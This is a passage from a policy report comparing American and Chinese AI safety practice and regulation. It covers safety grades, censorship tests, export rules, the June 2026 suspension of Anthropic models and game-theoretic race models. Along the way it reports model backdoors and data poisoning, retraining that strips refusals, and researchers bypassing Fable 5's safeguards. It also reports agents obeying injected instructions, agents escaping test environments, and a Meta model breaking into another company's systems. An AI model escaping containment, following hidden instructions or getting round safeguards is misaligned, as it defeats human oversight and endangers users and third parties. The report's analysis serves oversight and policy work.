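| 4 | Meta | United States | D+ |
| 5 | Z.ai | China | D+ or lower |
| 6 | Alibaba | China | D+ or lower |
| 7 | xAI | United States | F |
| 8 | DeepSeek | China | F |
| 9 | Mistral | France | F |

NDTV's article lists DeepSeek in both fifth and eighth place. Eighth place matches its F grade, which leaves fifth for Z.ai. The grades for Z.ai and Alibaba follow from their places in the ranking.

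American companies took the top four places, but two Chinese companies finished ahead of xAI, and the French company Mistral came last. Mistral operates under European law, so a country's reputation for regulation doesn't guarantee that its companies document their safety work. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said he was disappointed because Europe has been a leader in AI safety.

The ranking partly measures willingness to answer questions. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to FLI's survey, and they took the four lowest places. Some may do safety work they don't describe publicly. But customers and governments can't rely on work they don't know about, so it is reasonable to mark a company down for silence.

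Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its approach, which is to publish models that others can download and change. The objection has some merit where a rating rewards monitoring or account bans, which don't reach downloaded copies, but less for risk assessment or information sharing, which any developer can do before release. Mistral has also released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images according to rules written in plain language. A company that runs a downloaded model can use Shieldstral as a filter, a contribution that an index of corporate policies could easily undervalue.

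Outside testing depends more on release type than on country. CAISI needed no permission from Z.ai to test GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. Testing a closed model without its filters requires the developer's help, which American companies have given CAISI.

Tests on downloaded weights come too late to keep the weights private. UK AISI and CAISI nearly avoided this problem with Kimi K3 by publishing their joint assessment four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, but the way Moonshot was hosting the model limited them to a selected set of tests.

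Outside testers also need a company's cooperation to study the AI agents its staff use internally, whether or not the company releases its models' weights. METR's pilot assessment of the risk from such agents included no Chinese developers.

### Chinese safety frameworks

Two Chinese documents, both called version 2.0, show that people in China mean different things by AI safety. One of them, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, deals with severe risks from the most capable models. Its thresholds cover loss of control, which American laboratories also worry about. The framework is guidance, so its effect depends on whether companies use it.

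It suits a closed model such as Qwen4-Max better than it suits the open-weight models that Chinese companies are best known for, so Concordia AI and Z.ai later wrote a separate version for open-weight models.

The other document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, guidance from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Remler (2026) writes in *Red Lines* that the framework's list of safety risks includes challenges to the existing social order and the security of supply chains. Remler, a former State Department adviser at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that Chinese AI governance is a tool of political control and is not about safety in the Western sense.

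That does not describe everything Chinese institutions do. The Shanghai framework sets thresholds for dangers that have nothing to do with protecting the party, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability. But Remler has a point about official priorities. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who says Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. A Chinese developer can therefore have a demanding compliance process and still do little testing for the risks that CAISI and SaferAI measure.

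The number of safety documents is therefore a poor measure for comparing countries. A useful comparison would cover which dangers a company tests for, what result would stop a release, and whether outsiders can see the test. Few companies in any country answer all three questions fully.

### Concerns about the Chinese state

Remler argues that the most significant risks from Chinese AI come from the political system that shapes it. He writes that Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work and gives the authorities access to models' training data. His study is about American national security, and he doesn't ask the same questions about American models. Some of these questions are still important, and most would remain even if every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights.

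Having the weights helps with some of these concerns more than others.

| Concern | What outsiders can check with the weights | What the weights can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | How the model answers political questions, and whether retraining changes its answers | What a developer's own app blocks |
| Data access | Whether the model runs on a machine with no internet connection | What happens to data sent to the developer's service |
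| Military use | How well the model does tasks an army might want done | Who is using it |
| Hidden behaviour | Weaknesses that show up in testing | Whether a secret trigger would change the model's behaviour |

#### Censorship

Testers can measure censorship by asking a model political questions and comparing its answers with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. When CAISI did this with Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. Testing only in English would therefore have missed most of the censorship. In Chinese, Kimi was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored model CAISI had tested.

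People with the weights can also easily retrain the model to remove both political censorship and refusals that protect the public. Someone with little more than a month's experience in AI safety research altered Kimi K2.5 so that it answered against the party's interests every time, and also got it to answer harmful questions in great detail.

Most users won't retrain the model, so the developer's political choices will still reach many of them. A list of questions can also miss a subtle slant, such as when a model leaves an event out of a history lesson. Outsiders can measure only the censorship they think to look for, so they can't prove that a model has none.

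#### Data access

Who can see a user's data depends on where the model runs. If someone uses DeepSeek's app, their questions go to the company, and the Chinese authorities could demand them. If a business runs the weights on its own computers, its questions don't go to DeepSeek. The business can establish this without inspecting the weights, but it still has to check the software that runs the model. It also has to limit what an agent can send over the internet, because a hijacked agent could leak data no matter which country it comes from.

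The closed Qwen4-Max doesn't give customers this choice, because it runs on servers that Alibaba or its partners control. Weights published by other Chinese companies are safer in this respect than a closed Chinese service. Customers of a hosted service may not know where their data goes. Moonshot, for example, allegedly forwarded Kimi requests to Claude.

Dependence on an American service also gives the US government power over foreign users. NDTV reports that the US restriction on Mythos, which lasted from June 12 to June 30, 2026, was aimed at foreigners. It concerned access to a model, not to data, but a European company might reasonably worry about both.

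#### Military use

Since 2017, China has had a national policy of removing barriers between civilian technology and the military. Remler acknowledges that practical problems slow the policy, but argues that no Chinese company could refuse a request from the party. A closed Chinese model could therefore become available to the Chinese military but not to its rivals.

The developer's country matters much less when a model's weights are public, because any army can download them. The Chinese military, for example, has allegedly used Meta's models. An American ban on Chinese open-weight models wouldn't stop the Chinese military from using them, and a Chinese developer's promise to avoid military work wouldn't stop anyone from using a downloaded copy for military purposes.

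American developers also work with their government's armed forces. NDTV cites media reports that the US government used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran. FLI criticised the company for this and said several developers had gradually abandoned earlier bans on military use. But the Pentagon also banned Anthropic after disagreements over AI safety. If Remler is right that a Chinese company couldn't refuse, that dispute shows a difference between the two systems. A company's refusal may do little to limit military use, however, because the military can turn to another supplier.

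#### Hidden behaviour

A developer could train a model to have a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular trigger. For example, the model might write secure code for most customers but leave a subtle flaw whenever a prompt mentions a certain government agency. A developer might add a backdoor at a state's request, or an attacker might plant one by secretly adding examples to the training data.

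Having the weights helps investigators search for a backdoor, because they can try millions of prompts in private, examine the model's internal activity and compare different versions. But weights are numbers that can't be read like a program's source code, and nobody can try every possible prompt, so a failed search would make a backdoor less likely without ruling it out. Retraining might remove a backdoor, but someone who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check that it has gone.

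Remler warns that Chinese models can carry exploitable vulnerabilities into foreign systems, citing CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. This is a serious weakness, but it isn't evidence that anyone planted it. The American model Nemotron followed hidden instructions in 11 of Superagent's 12 attempts, which isn't evidence of sabotage by the US government either. Poor training is a simpler explanation for both results.

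For sensitive uses, such as writing software for a power station, a buyer may reasonably avoid a developer that a hostile state could pressure, even without evidence of a backdoor. Buyers outside the United States have to make the same judgement about closed American models, because they can test the models' answers but can't inspect the weights.

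## How laws reach open and closed models

Governments can enforce rules only against people, companies and equipment within their reach. For a closed model, the obvious target for enforcement is the single company that controls every copy. Once a developer has published the weights, governments also have to deal with whoever distributes, runs or misuses the copies, often in another country.

### Six points where law can act

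| Point | What a law can do there | What remains after publication | Does the developer's country matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Require tests, reports or safeguards, or block a release | Duties for the next model and for the developer's own service | Yes, unless the developer needs customers in the country that makes the law |
| Chips | Limit who can buy or rent the machines used for training | Slower training of later models | Yes, because export controls single out countries |
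| Download platform | Order it to remove a model or vet downloaders | Most of it, though existing copies keep working | Little; the platform's location matters more |
| Cloud host | Require identity checks, filters or removal | All of it | Little; the host's location matters more |
| Business user | Forbid some uses or attach conditions | All of it | Only if the rule singles out foreign models |
| Person who causes harm | Punish them or make them pay | All of it, if investigators can find them | No |

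If the US government had wanted to stop people using GLM-5.3 after Z.ai published it in August, it would have had little power over Z.ai, a Chinese company. It could have ordered Hugging Face to delete the files, told American cloud companies to stop running the model and forbidden American businesses to use it. It could also have prosecuted anyone who used the model to attack a hospital. But copies on servers in Brazil or Singapore would have kept working.

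The US government would have as little power over the developer of a closed Chinese model, such as Qwen4-Max, as over the developer of an open-weight one. But blocking the service would be more effective for a closed model, because Americans would have no copy to download.

Before a model is released, a government has the most power over its own companies. After release, it can act on platforms, hosts and users in its territory, whichever country the model came from.

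### The rules and their status

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Lighter duties under a free licence, except for models with systemic risk |
| White House testing framework | Final since August 2026; voluntary and unpublished | Reportedly leaves them out |
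| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | Same duties as for closed models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 | Same duties as for closed models |
| US rule on overseas computing power | In force since November 19, 2026 | Same as for closed models; acts during training |
| China's rules for public AI services | In force since August 2023 | Cover services offered to the public in China |
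| China's export registration for AI technology | Interim duty since October 16, 2026, alongside a draft catalogue | Unclear |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether paid or free, wherever the company is based. Developers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the model. Article 53 lifts the documentation and information duties if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, along with information about its architecture and use.

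The exemption depends on the licence as well as the weights. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a licence does not qualify if some commercial users need a separate one. GLM-5.2's MIT licence would qualify, but Kimi K3's probably would not, because a company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. An attacker can download either model, so whether a model's licence qualifies has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

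The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning those whose abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their developers must test them (including by simulating attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

That threshold can miss an efficient model. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active at a time (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or about 240 billion operations per token for this model. Training would reach 10^25 operations only after about 42 trillion tokens. A developer that used fewer could publish one of the strongest open-weight models without triggering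 the presumption. The Commission can still designate such a model based on its abilities, but only after someone has examined it.

These duties mostly don't apply to people who alter a published model. Under the guidelines, someone who alters a model normally counts as its provider only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who posts an uncensored version does not count as a provider under the Act, though they may break other laws.

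Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic could comply with a withdrawal order by switching a model off. Z.ai could delete its download page, but the Commission would then have to pursue the platforms and hosts that carry other copies. It may also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in Europe.

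The first formal use of these powers will probably concern closed models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January, because AI agents had escaped from test environments over the summer. Officially, the Commission had only requested information. It received the companies' answers on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

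The companies could argue that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Article 55 partly supports the Commission, because it requires developers to address risks from a model's development. If the Commission loses this argument, the Act will have little effect on powerful models that companies use only internally, including any whose weights they intend to publish.

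### The White House framework and state laws

No federal law in the United States requires a developer to test a frontier model before release. A White House executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary process instead. The order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to design a classified test of hacking ability to determine which models count as "covered", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any power to require a licence for developing or distributing a model.

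The administration has not published the resulting framework, so public knowledge of it comes from people who attended briefings. They told Axios that it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, and that it defines neither condition clearly (*Scoop*, 2026). During a 30-day review, the company limits its own employees' access to the model and keeps detailed logs of who uses it. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering adding open-weight models.

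Leaving open-weight models out of Trump's AI framework is hard to defend on safety grounds, since nobody can recall published weights. One practical explanation is that a voluntary process depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said China doesn't care about that. But this doesn't explain leaving out the open-weight models of Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, which have good reason to want Washington's goodwill.

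Outsiders can't judge how well the reviews work. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had submitted its Astra model.

The US government has also influenced who else can test closed models. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in the Greek news site Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1, although it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Governments cannot delay testers this way once a model's weights are public.

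A second voluntary document, which President Trump signed with company leaders at the end of September, covers open models as well as closed ones. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside assessments, and oversight by a committee of each company's board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage suggesting that it may make sense to turn these steps into law. For now, the accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

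State law already imposes some binding duties. California's SB 53 applies most fully to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights, but this duty ends for a model when the developer publishes its weights. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

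These laws require disclosure but don't forbid a dangerous release. The revenue threshold leaves out small companies from any country, including some that could publish a strong model. Congress could override the states. In June, Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan discussion draft that would create federal rules and temporarily displace some state AI laws.

Other bills in Congress focus on China's access to American technology. The Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in January and was still pending in late June, would let export officials regulate remote use of controlled technology. The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, both pending in August, would tighten controls on chips. The three bills would make Chinese models harder to build without setting any safety standard for them.

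### China's registration and export rules

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm. A business in China that builds a public chatbot on downloaded weights therefore has duties for its own service. The measures don't cover a company in Canada that runs the same weights.

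On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 items, many of them in AI, to China's list of export-controlled technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 items that would be banned from export and 26 that would need a licence. The ministries planned to take comments for a month. In the meantime, Chinese companies have to register exports of anything on the draft list in advance, so officials will see what they are exporting before deciding what to license.

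A company has to register when it transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it abroad or comes under foreign control. An open licence lets people everywhere use a model, so the duty could arguably cover published weights. It has not stopped publication so far, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. If Beijing later required licences for such releases, it could restrict Chinese open-weight models far more effectively than Washington can, because it could stop developers before they publish.

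China still has no general AI law, although the State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024.

### The June 2026 suspension

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Within days, Z.ai published a strong open-weight model. People on several sides of the debate have drawn lessons from this sequence, but some accounts are unclear about the dates.

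| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | The order arrives at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| June 13 | Z.ai opens GLM-5.2 to subscribers to its paid coding plan |
| June 16 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| June 26 | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the remaining controls; access returns on July 1 |

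GLM-5.2's weights were released on June 16, four days after the suspension. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* dates the launch to June 13, one day after the suspension, but that is when subscribers got access. Willison gives both dates, NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026) lists June 16 for the Hugging Face release, and Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched* (2026) noted at the launch that the weights were not yet out.

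#### The order and its legal basis

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The Commerce Department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

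The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the bypass narrow and said it revealed minor, already known flaws. Weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in the company's later tests. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, also judged Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

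Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export law might apply to a model's weights, to dangerous information in its answers, or to any use of it. Weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have affected foreign employees and few others. To cut off customers, Commerce had to treat sending a question and receiving an answer as an export.

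That was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, concluding that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The order also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet it covered foreign nationals from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question.

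#### What the case shows

The case shows how much power a government has over a closed model when it has power over the developer. One letter led to the removal of Fable 5 worldwide within hours. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the export control bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

Both conditions mattered. An order could not have recalled published weights or made a Chinese developer shut down its own service.

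The case also shows an advantage of keeping control of the weights. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of attempts, and applied it to every user when the model returned. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

There is little reason to think that the suspension caused Z.ai's release. A company can't train a frontier model in a day, and Codersera noted that Z.ai had released its previous model the same way in March, first to subscribers and later as weights. Z.ai did use the suspension in its marketing, presenting it as evidence that customers can't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%, though investors may also have liked the model.

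The dates also don't show that GLM-5.2 replaced Fable 5. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online throughout, and GLM-5.2 was closer in hacking ability to the older Opus 4.6. A count of customers who switched would be better evidence.

*The Next Web* calls Anthropic's position inconsistent. In June the company objected that the government was restricting an ability people could find elsewhere, and supporters of open weights make the same objection to bans on Chinese models. But the article concedes that Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it could still monitor and repair. Someone can consistently defend selling such access and oppose publishing the weights.

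The episode also made the voluntary framework look less optional, because companies now know that an order can follow if they decline a review. Around the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations approved by the White House, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

### Testing open and closed models alike

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the reasons for reviewing closed models before release also apply to open-weight ones. One of his examples is Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during a test. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and he sees no reason for that plan to exempt the newer model from review. He would ban models that fail the review and enforce the ban through download platforms and cloud companies.

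Critics reply that testing is pointless because attackers can remove the safeguards from a published model. MacCarthy answers that people can remove them from closed models too. This is his weakest point, because the developer of a closed model can refuse a customer's fine-tuning job or close the account. A better answer is to test the altered version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and base the decision on the result.

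The best objection is that the rule would bind American developers much more tightly than Chinese ones. Meta would have to wait for approval, while Z.ai could release a model before the government tested it, and copies would have spread widely by the time testing finished. An essay in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push foreign governments, universities and start-ups towards Chinese models.

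MacCarthy proposes making the tests a condition of selling in the United States and seeking an agreement with China. The condition would have some influence on Chinese developers, because they also sell access to their models and want American customers. It would have less influence on a developer that gives its model away and earns its money at home. Equal testing would still close the gap in the current framework for Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and a test that few models fail would drive few users abroad.

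Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* would instead reward laboratories that regularly publish capable models, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. The reward would be protection from competition law, which leading laboratories want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. However, a fixed publication schedule could put pressure on the evaluators. The proposal itself says that the range of models strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

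### Limiting business use of Chinese models

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that CAISI test Chinese models quickly, publish the results and use them to write standards for trustworthy models. The standards would start as voluntary guidance, which government contracts could later make compulsory. The Commerce Department could then bar American companies from hosting models that fall short. The department set a precedent in 2024 when it banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In 2025 it set another by restricting a whole category of products, connected-car technology from China and Russia.

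The case for limits is strongest for sensitive work, such as writing software for a power station. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers politically sensitive.

A model's country of origin is a poor substitute for its test results. The essay argues that no Chinese model would come close to passing its proposed standards, yet GLM-5.2 did well against known hijacking attacks in CAISI's test. A standard applied equally to models from every country might also reject an American model such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

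A broader ban would also deprive defenders of useful tools without stopping attackers abroad, as ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argues. Restrictions only on use in power grids, weapons and government networks would avoid most of that harm, but they would be harder to enforce than they sound, because code written for a start-up may later reach a defence contractor.

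### Export controls on weights and chips

In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of some closed models on the export control list. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the rule exempted published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. A new control could require American developers to get a licence before publishing their strongest models.

Such a control would work only before publication and only on companies under American law. Export rules also contain an exception for software that is already widely available, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a plausible defence even for Anthropic's closed models. The exception would fit much better for weights that anyone can download. An essay in Just Security also objects that developers would have to check who their users are, which would end open access. According to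 Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, export controls have a role only at particular chokepoints once weights are public.

Chips are a chokepoint that gives Washington its strongest leverage over a Chinese developer before it releases a model. A rule in force since November 19 requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators that already do so need permission by February 17, 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

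The rule may already be affecting plans. Sources told Reuters that it could push Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in The Business Times. Moonshot expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power. If no other developer filled the gap, defenders would get several more months to prepare for each new level of ability.

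The same report makes it hard to attribute the delay to the rule alone. GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. In November, Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing base of 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claimed that a new design let the model match others three or four times as large.

The best objection to chip controls as a safety measure is that they slow all Chinese models equally, however carefully the companies test them, and so give companies no reason to improve their testing. The controls also encourage Chinese companies to find other suppliers. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, while Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 critical for showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, Washington will lose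 much of the influence that chip controls give it.

### Duties on hosts

Cloud hosts are the most promising place to regulate the largest open-weight models after release, because few people can run those models at home. A law could require hosts to verify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, filter dangerous requests, keep records and refuse to run models known to lack safeguards. The same law could apply equally to Kimi, GLM and Muse Spark Open.

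Some hosts now do little to check the models they offer. Microsoft once said that it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before offering it. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Microsoft's current documentation leaves customers to evaluate the risks of models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight models. Legal responsibility would give hosts a reason to test these models for risks.

The best objection is that attackers can use a host in another country, or avoid hosts by running a model on their own computers or on bare machines rented from a cloud company. Requiring cloud companies to inspect rented machines would catch more attackers, but would also end the privacy that draws hospitals and businesses to open weights.

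Heavy duties could also favour Amazon, Google and Microsoft over small hosts that can't afford a compliance team. A law could limit that damage by setting strict rules only for hosts that offer models that test above a set level of hacking or biological ability. It could also require identity checks for the largest rentals of bare machines, without requiring anyone to monitor what customers do with them.

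## Why competition could lead developers to cut safety: models and experiments

A race to the bottom could start because safety tests take time, and a developer that waits for the results may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, to identify conditions that would give a company a reason to cut back on safety, though their models can't be used to estimate how often AI companies do so. Publishing weights could change several of these conditions.

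### A race between teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model has five parts:

- Capability is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum.
- Safety is a level that each team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
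- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Taking precautions therefore costs a team ground.
- The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI succeeds with a probability of 70% and causes a disaster with a probability of 30%.
- Enmity is how much a team minds losing. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a team considers it as bad as a disaster.

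Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level follows a simple formula:

winner's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity (or 1, if the result is higher)

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.0, its rival has 0.4, and enmity is 0.8. The leader divides its lead of 0.6 by 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. Its score is 1.0 − 0.75 = 0.25. To beat that, the rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.15, so winning would be worth less than 0.15 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.75 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.15, so the rival has no reason to cut further. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the rival would have a reason to overtake it.

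If the rival's capability rises to 0.9, the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.125, and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5%. The only change is that the rival has become better at building AI; no one has become more reckless or worse at safety research.

| Lead | Winner's safety at enmity 0.8 | Winner's safety at enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

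In the model, a narrow lead and strong enmity between companies both reduce safety. The numbers show the direction of these effects but don't forecast their size, because nobody can measure a company's enmity and the model subtracts safety from capability as if they were in the same units.

### More teams and more information

The formula above applies when teams know everyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capability, and when they don't know even their own. The last case could arise if a company knows its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. The table applies their formulas to a race with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2.

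| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes this race more dangerous. With five teams, the best two are likely to be closer together, and each team has less to lose by taking a risk because it probably wouldn't have won anyway.

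More surprisingly, knowing each other's capabilities can lead teams to take greater risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, two strong teams can find out that they are almost equally capable, and the winner then cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

Both results have exceptions. If enmity is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 0.4, public knowledge lowers the chance of disaster with two teams from 82% to 73%. When capability matters much more than shortcuts and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk slightly, because a weak team is less likely to win.

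### When luck matters

In that model the higher score always wins, but research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which the one with the lower score can still win. A quantity called decisiveness sets how much a small advantage improves the odds. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is about 52% at a decisiveness of 1, 62% at 5 and 99% at 50. When decisiveness is extremely high, the model becomes the same as the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

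Risk generally rises with decisiveness because cutting safety is more likely to win the race. Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer knowing each other's progress. They compete less if they learn that the gap between them is wide, but both cut safety if they learn that it is narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was higher.

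Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. They argue that credible information might have prevented that race. But the cases illustrate the model rather than test it, because they chose four cases to match the four combinations of a wide or narrow gap with public or private information.

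In this model, a competitor's country matters through enmity and through how much the state minds a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to mind more, citing research on military casualties. If that is right, a democracy would take less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. Nothing in the model suggests that one side's precautions are independent of the other's.

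### A race with many rounds

AI companies also earn money before anyone reaches a final goal. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which two developers choose between safe and unsafe work. Safe work costs money and moves a developer forward one step per round. Unsafe work avoids that cost and is faster, at 1.5 steps per round in most of the examples. The developers share the income from a market in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that works unsafely may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains, or get caught and lose a round's income.

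Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best choice. Some always work safely, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move.

If the final prize is much larger than the income along the way, two thresholds determine the outcome:

- Two safe developers share the prize equally. Two unsafe ones also share it, but get there 1.5 times as fast if they avoid a setback. Safety is better for both when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%.
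- An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize. If a developer is equally likely to face either kind, safe work pays better only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%.

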